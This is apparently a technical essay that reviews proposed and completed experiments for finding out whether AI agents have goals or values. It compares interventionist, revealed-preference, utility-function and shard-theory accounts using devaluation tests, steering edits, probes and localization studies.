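An experiment can show that an agent isn't organized the way an account leads us to expect, or that the account gives bad forecasts, but it can't prove a definition false. The table lists six tests and what each account predicts for them. "Utility function" here means a working component of the agent, since a utility function that merely summarizes choices makes the same predictions as revealed preference. "No prediction" means the account is compatible with any result.

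| Test | Interventionist definition | Revealed preference | Utility function | Shards | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched choices: two differently built agents with the same record enter new situations | The agent whose best locus has more reach keeps its aim more often | Both agents keep the ranking they showed before | An agent with a scoring component keeps its aim wherever its beliefs are right | Choices change as situations grow less like those in training | In part |
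| Devaluation: an outcome loses its worth, and the agent must act without feedback | Editing the locus for the outcome has the same effect as devaluing it | An agent that refuses the outcome also stops working for it | The agent stops working for the outcome at once | The agent keeps working where a strong cue triggers the action | In part, but not in language models |
| Held-out kinds: an edit found in some kinds of situation meets another kind | Some edit still works and leaves competence and beliefs intact | No prediction | Editing the scores works in every kind | An edit works only where the context activates the edited shard | In part |
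| One edit or many | No prediction | No prediction | One edit redirects the agent in every context | Each context needs its own edit | In part |
| Beliefs or aims | Edits to aims leave beliefs intact and last longer than edits to beliefs | No prediction | Experimenters can edit scores and beliefs separately | No prediction | In part |
| Trade-offs: an edit changes choices among many goods | No prediction | The edited agent still has a consistent ranking | The changes add up from one pair of goods to the next | The changes depend on what else is in view | No |

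### Two agents with the same record

An experimenter can create the two agents by training. One network, whose architecture allows it to plan, learns to fetch red balls by reinforcement. Another network, too simple to plan, learns only to copy the first one's moves. Training continues until the two agree in 99 percent of new rooms like those used in training. In those rooms, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed would give both networks almost the same score for fetching red balls. The experimenter then tests both networks in larger rooms, rooms that require a detour, and rooms with a red cube and a blue ball.

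The experiment needs three controls. A second planner with a different random seed shows how much two agents of the same design differ anyway. Some of the new rooms should contain only one object, which each network has to fetch to show that it can navigate them. The experimenter should also leave out rooms where every move has the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid where the cheese has become a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit of the hole.

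If the planner and the copy disagree in the new rooms more often than the two planners do, the ranking inferred from their shared record is wrong about at least one of them. That would count against revealed preference as a way to forecast behavior. If the planner and the copy never disagree, their difference in design doesn't matter for forecasting. A planner that ignores red balls in rooms it perceives correctly probably has no stable scoring component. If choices change no more in very strange rooms than in slightly strange ones, that would be evidence against shard theory.

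To get a prediction from the interventionist definition, the experimenter must first find the locus with the most reach in each network. If the network with the lower maximum reach then keeps to red balls more reliably, reach is a poor guide to what an agent will do when nobody edits it.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains why the matching can't settle the question by itself. An agent is behaviorally goal-directed if describing it in terms of a goal predicts its actions better than other descriptions do. It is mechanistically goal-directed if its internals divide into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The post compares this distinction to the one between two types of abstract machine in computer science, one that can follow several paths at once and one that follows a single path. For every machine of the first type, there is one of the second type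 that gives the same outputs, so nobody can tell from the outputs which type a machine is. But the single-path version usually needs exponentially more internal states. The table agent also has to grow, because it needs another entry for every room.

The post conjectures that when goals are complicated enough and environments varied enough, behavior that looks goal-directed will come from a goal-directed mechanism. Its example of different mechanisms producing the same behavior is a pair of maze-solvers, one that uses good rules of thumb and one that searches the maze systematically. A commenter objected that the two would behave alike only in the mazes someone had considered. If so, the conjecture can be tested in the new rooms.

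### Devaluing an outcome for an artificial agent

Reinforcement learning researchers have a version of the devaluation experiment. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced it to test whether an agent uses what it knows about the world to revise its plans, and noted that very different internal processes can produce similar behavior. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) made the experiment simpler and more robust.

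The agent's world has two exits. In the first phase, one exit gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. Then the reward at the first exit falls to 1. The agent learns about this only in a small zone around that exit, and it can't leave the zone without ending the episode. The experimenters then test it across the whole world. An agent that uses the new reward when it plans will head for the second exit from places it hasn't visited since the change.

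Wan and colleagues first compared three simple agents that learn a model of their world. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only the one that kept revising its estimates for randomly chosen places adapted to the change. Another revised only the estimate for the place where it stood, so what it learned about the change didn't affect its estimates outside the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions assumed it would keep behaving as before. After the change, these last two mostly moved back and forth and earned no reward. A fourth agent, with no model of the world, kept walking to the devalued exit and received a reward of 1. This comparison is also a partial version of the matched-choices test, since the agents matched in how much reward they earned but not in each move.

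PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known systems that learn a model of the world from images, also adapted poorly, as MuZero had in earlier work. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) tries to fix this by changing what an agent forgets from its store of past experience. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) made the test harder by adding rewards that vary at random and, in one version, a change in how the environment works.

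An agent can fail this test because its value estimates are out of date. The agent that revised only the estimate for its current position had learned that the exit now gave a reward of 1, and it did choose actions by looking up estimated values, but it had not updated its estimates for other positions. Before treating a failure as evidence against a utility function, an experimenter should therefore check whether the change reached the component that scores outcomes.

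*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would use agents such as language models to compare two theories of compulsive behavior in people. Two identical copies of an agent learn by reward to respond to cues, one training briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter then devalues the reward, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent it is now worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. If compulsion comes from excessive habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding. It should still know which response earns what, and silencing the pathway from cue to response should make it stop. If compulsion comes from weak control by goals, both copies should keep responding even with that pathway silenced, and both should have poor knowledge of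 outcomes.

The same design, with two changes, can test accounts of value. First, the agent learns that one action earns copper tokens and another earns silver ones, so the experimenter can use the silver action to check whether the agent has become less active overall. Second, in one copy of the agent, the experimenter leaves copper's worth unchanged but edits the part that seems to hold the agent's interest in copper. If that part is a locus, this copy should stop taking the copper action and keep taking the silver one, as should a copy for which copper has become worthless.

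Different results would count against each account. An edit that doesn't shift behavior broadly counts against the claim that the agent's values are located where the edit was made. An agent that scores copper as worthless and still works for it isn't choosing by its scores. An agent that refuses free copper but works for it has made choices that imply opposite rankings, which is a problem for revealed preference. Shard theory would lose ground if long-trained agents stopped working for copper immediately, whatever cues were present. The experimenter should vary task difficulty as well as training length, because animals also tend to act for the outcome in complex tasks, according to the review *Predictive representations* (2024).

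Language models are harder to test because they have read about habits and could be acting out what they have read. Schulz and Scheuber propose testing a "told copy" of the model, which skips the training and reads a description of it instead. If the told copy behaves the same way as the trained model, the experiment can't show whether the trained model is only acting. They examined 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce similar states in them, and none had used such a test to rule out this explanation.

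Berg and Kaiser steered a language model to make one zone seem better or worse. This comes close to devaluation, but the experiment did not include an action that the model had already learned as a way to reach the zone.

### How far one edit carries

Suppose a developer thinks a language-model agent values thrift. The agent spends its user's money, schedules meetings, orders computing time, plans trips and advises on household budgets. The experimenter looks for an internal edit that makes the agent more lavish in four of these five kinds of task, writes down a prediction for the fifth, and tests it there. The experimenter repeats this with each kind of task left out in turn. To see how much change was possible in the omitted kind, the experimenter can compare the edit's effect there with that of an edit fitted directly to it. The experimenter also repeats the whole search with the labels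 "thrifty" and "lavish" shuffled, since a flexible search may find an edit that works even when there is no real pattern to find.

If edits work well within each kind of task but never in an omitted one, thrift isn't one of the agent's values at that breadth under the interventionist definition, and the agent is also unlikely to have a single scoring component for money. If they work equally well everywhere, there is little reason to explain the behavior by context-triggered shards. Neither result would count against revealed preference, which concerns only the choices an agent makes and not what would change them.

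A variation on this design measures how many separate edits it takes to shift the agent's behavior on every kind of task. The experimenter fits one edit to each kind of task and tests every edit on every kind, which gives 25 reach scores for five kinds. If the agent has a single scoring component, an edit with a reach of 0.8 on the kind of task it was fitted to should have nearly the same reach on the others. If the agent has five separate shards, the edit's reach on the others might be only 0.05. Edits for spending and trips might also work on each other's tasks but have no effect on scheduling, which would suggest that one shard covers both spending and trips.

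Two things can make separate values look like one. A very strong edit may overwhelm the network in every context, so the experimenter should compare edits at the same modest strength. Different values may also act through a shared final step. If every kind of task ends with a choice between "option A" and "option B", and the lavish option is always B, an edit that makes the agent say "B" will shift it toward the lavish option in every task. Shuffling the positions of the options removes this problem.

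Researchers have run parts of these tests. The cheese vector from one maze seldom worked in another, while Che and Wu's directions for value conflicts usually worked on conflicts they hadn't used to find those directions. But all their conflicts were written requests. Nobody has yet fitted edits for one value in several quite different kinds of activity and tested each edit in the other activities.

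### Separating beliefs from aims

To tell whether an edit changed what an agent believes or what it wants, the experimenter needs tasks in which those changes would lead to different behavior. Suppose a red ball is in the left alcove and an edit sends the agent to the right alcove. The experimenter asks the agent where the ball is, and on another run tells it to stay away from the ball. If the edit made the agent believe the ball is on the right, the agent will say so and avoid the right alcove. If the edit changed the agent's aim, the agent will say the ball is on the left and avoid the left alcove.

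In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used this kind of reasoning on a simpler system. They trained language models to keep track of a state while reading a list of moves. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves, and the model wrote this bit down after each move. They then changed the bit in the model's activations but left the written text unchanged. If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the new bit. It did so 80 and 91 percent of the time in two versions of the task, compared with about 2 percent for edits along random directions. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed to match. The edit had therefore changed what the model was computing from, rather than just pushing it toward some answer.

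They conclude that an edit changes a state only if later computation uses the new value as that state. By this standard, if an edit changes an agent's target color to blue, the agent should not only walk to a blue ball but also plan a detour to reach one, ask for a key if the ball is locked away, and stop looking once it has found one.

A further test is whether the effect of an edit lasts. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that "store and stabilise goal information". One way to look for stability is to make an edit once, without repeating it, and then let the agent look around. A false belief about a visible ball should disappear when the agent sees the ball again, but a changed aim should survive because nothing in the room contradicts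 it.

The commenter who proposed the interventionist definition expected edits to beliefs to work less well as agents become smarter. Experimenters could test this by comparing edits to beliefs with edits to aims in a series of increasingly capable agents that can check their surroundings. If edits to beliefs kept working as well as edits to aims, one of the main reasons for accepting the definition would be gone. If no edit ever redirected an agent without also changing where it says things are, both the definition and the idea of a separate utility function would be hard to defend for that agent.

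The comparison is fair only if changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of editing a model so that it places Tokyo in France. The model should then also place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe. Across four models, the best method achieved such changes only 30 to 45 percent of the time on average. An incomplete edit might let the agent go back to its old behavior, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that beliefs are a poor place to intervene.

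Several projects have looked for goals without making this comparison. In 2023, researchers working on an approach they called objective detection reasoned that whatever selects an agent's actions must contain information about its target. They trained probes on maze networks like the one Turner's team studied. In a network trained to fetch cheese, the probes could read the positions of the cheese and the mouse from the middle and later layers. They could read the position of a red gem, which was irrelevant to the network's task, about as well as they could in a network with random weights. An overseer could use this difference to guess which object the network was pursuing. But the researchers pointed out that an agent trying to avoid the cheese would need the same information, and that their method couldn't separate an objective from the agent's other knowledge of the world.

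*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined probes with tests of behavior. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids that GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate, or swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in its performance. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

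More than half of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map decoded by a probe, but this finding should be treated with some caution. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid. On average they fit it slightly worse, with 82.5 percent of moves optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 percent on the real one. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves, but any looser standard would be expected to do that. The map also became harder to decode after the model had reasoned about its move, with the probe's accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 percent.

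Another study of the same model suggests the opposite. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B and two other language models in small grids where they could see only adjacent squares. They used a probe to read from the model how good each possible move was, given what it had seen so far. In 37.5 percent of situations, the probe identified the best move but GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse one. Both were wrong in only 0.2 percent. On this evidence, nearly all of the model's mistakes came from failing to use information it had. But the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it may be better at extracting them than the model is. To find out whether the mistakes come from false beliefs or unused ones, someone would have to correct the model's internal map and see whether its moves improve.

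### Do the trade-offs add up?

An agent with a utility function has one score for each good, and an edit that changes those scores should change its trade-offs in an orderly way. Suppose the experimenter offers an agent many pairs from a list of ten goods, both before and after an edit. For each pair, the odds of choosing A over B are the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. If the agent tends to choose whatever scores higher, with some randomness, the logarithm of these odds is proportional to the difference between the two scores. The edit's effects must then satisfy

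shift(A over C) = shift(A over B) + shift(B over C),

where each shift is the change in the log odds. Suppose an agent is indifferent among tea, coffee and juice. After an edit it chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time, a shift of 1, and coffee over juice 62 percent of the time, a shift of 0.5. It should then choose tea over juice 82 percent of the time, which corresponds to a shift of 1.5. If it does so only 55 percent of the time, no set of new scores can explain the edit. Ten goods make 45 pairs, and nine numbers have to account for the shifts in all of them.

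The same choices can test for shards if the experimenter also varies the setting. An agent whose interest in tea depends on context might show a large shift when the offer mentions breakfast and none when it mentions a football match. A utility function could represent this only if tea at breakfast and tea at a match counted as different goods. But shards that add their influences together in every setting would produce the same shift in each, so a constant shift wouldn't rule out shards.

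The unedited agent has to pass the consistency test first. Ajavi and colleagues found that language models are often slightly inconsistent when choosing between options of similar value, and an experimenter could mistake this noise for an effect of the edit. Repeating the experiment with edits along control directions shows how large the deviations normally are. If the unedited agent has a consistent ranking and the edited one has none, the experimenter can't use revealed preference to determine what the edited agent values.

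An edit might also change how carefully an agent chooses without changing what it prefers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate these. Leaving out some of its terms, the chance of choosing action *a* among *n* actions is

P(*a*) = ε/*n* + (1 − ε) · exp(β*q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*q*(*a*′)),

where *q*(*a*) is the value of the action, β is how strongly the agent favors better actions, and ε is how often it chooses blindly. The full model also allows for agents that discount the distant future, plan only a few steps ahead, or tend to repeat themselves. An experimenter could fit it before and after an edit. If β fell by half and the values stayed the same, the edit made the agent more erratic and left its preferences alone.

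Nobody seems to have run this test. Abootorabi and colleagues came closest when they compared steering's side effects with Schwartz's circle, but they didn't check whether the models' trade-offs between pairs added up.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

All but one of these tests depend on editing an agent, and an edit can succeed without revealing anything about how the agent normally works. One reason is that the edit can be much larger than the changes that normally occur inside the agent. Shih and colleagues studied a common type of steering vector, made by averaging what certain attention heads compute while a model does a task. In two cases where steering worked well, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally occurs at that point in the network when the model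 switches to the task. At the normal size, the vectors had very little effect. Copying in the activations at that one layer from a run in which the model was doing the task also did almost nothing.

A push that large puts the network in a condition that never occurs in ordinary use. It may still be useful to a developer, but it is weak evidence about the part the network uses. Experimenters should therefore report how strong an edit is relative to natural variation and show its effect at several strengths, including the natural one.

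Researchers usually compare an edit with a random direction of the same size, but this is a weak test. A network's activations can vary in thousands of directions, and a random one will mostly miss the few that matter for a given task. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, Llama responded specifically to the vector for its task, whereas Qwen responded to several other directions that also came from structured data. A random baseline alone would have made the two models look equally specific. Luo and colleagues used a stronger control by building a direction with their usual method after shuffling the link between activations and values. This direction had the same size and similar origins but carried no information about value.

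Their method also bears on how to choose a steering direction. Pushing activations along a probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. The researchers instead learned how activations change naturally when the values of actions change. In the grids, for example, they compared observations that differed only in whether a square was blocked. They fitted a matrix B so that the change in activations was approximately B times the change in values, then used B to calculate each edit. These edits affected the models' choices more consistently, mostly in later layers. A controller that applied them when the probe and the model disagreed raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on a simulated shopping task from 0.358 to 0.452, where 1 is perfect.

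In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is best edited where the network stores it. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as which city a landmark is in. To locate a fact, they scrambled the model's representation of the subject, restored the original activations a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then rewrote the fact by changing the weights at various layers.

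Hase and colleagues found that where a fact seemed to be stored barely predicted where editing would work. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the fact's location raised this to only 94.8 percent. At one layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts that seemed to be stored there. The main editing method succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. Other methods and other kinds of edit left more, but location still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, which allows an edit elsewhere to override it. They tested short factual prompts in models of up to six billion parameters, so values in larger models might behave differently.

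Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness, which is closer to a value. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and steering at those heads made the model more truthful. Steering at 16 random heads worked much less well, so the chosen ones looked special. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the model. When they edited just one head at a time, five of 24 picked at random worked just as well, and probes had not singled out any of them.

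More recent results are less discouraging but mixed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) located layers that seemed responsible for the failures of language-model agents, then trained either those layers alone or the model more widely on the same corrections. In a Qwen model, the restricted training adjusted 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. The model then needed slightly more human intervention (0.225 against 0.205), but its other behavior was damaged less. Results varied across five model families, and the paper calls localized editing "neither miracle nor mirage". In one version of Shih and colleagues' state-tracking task, cutting one connection removed 94 percent of the edit's effect. In the other version, no single part accounted for more than 24 percent.

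For the interventionist definition, these findings matter less to reach than to the requirement that a locus help produce the agent's current behavior. Editing shows where someone can change an agent, but finding out what the agent relies on now requires restoring or removing activations. Wang and Veitch's random heads may resemble the planner's empty override slot. An experimenter who finds a working edit should therefore look for equally strong edits elsewhere in the network, then disable all of these places in the unedited agent, separately and together, to see which ones its preference depends on.
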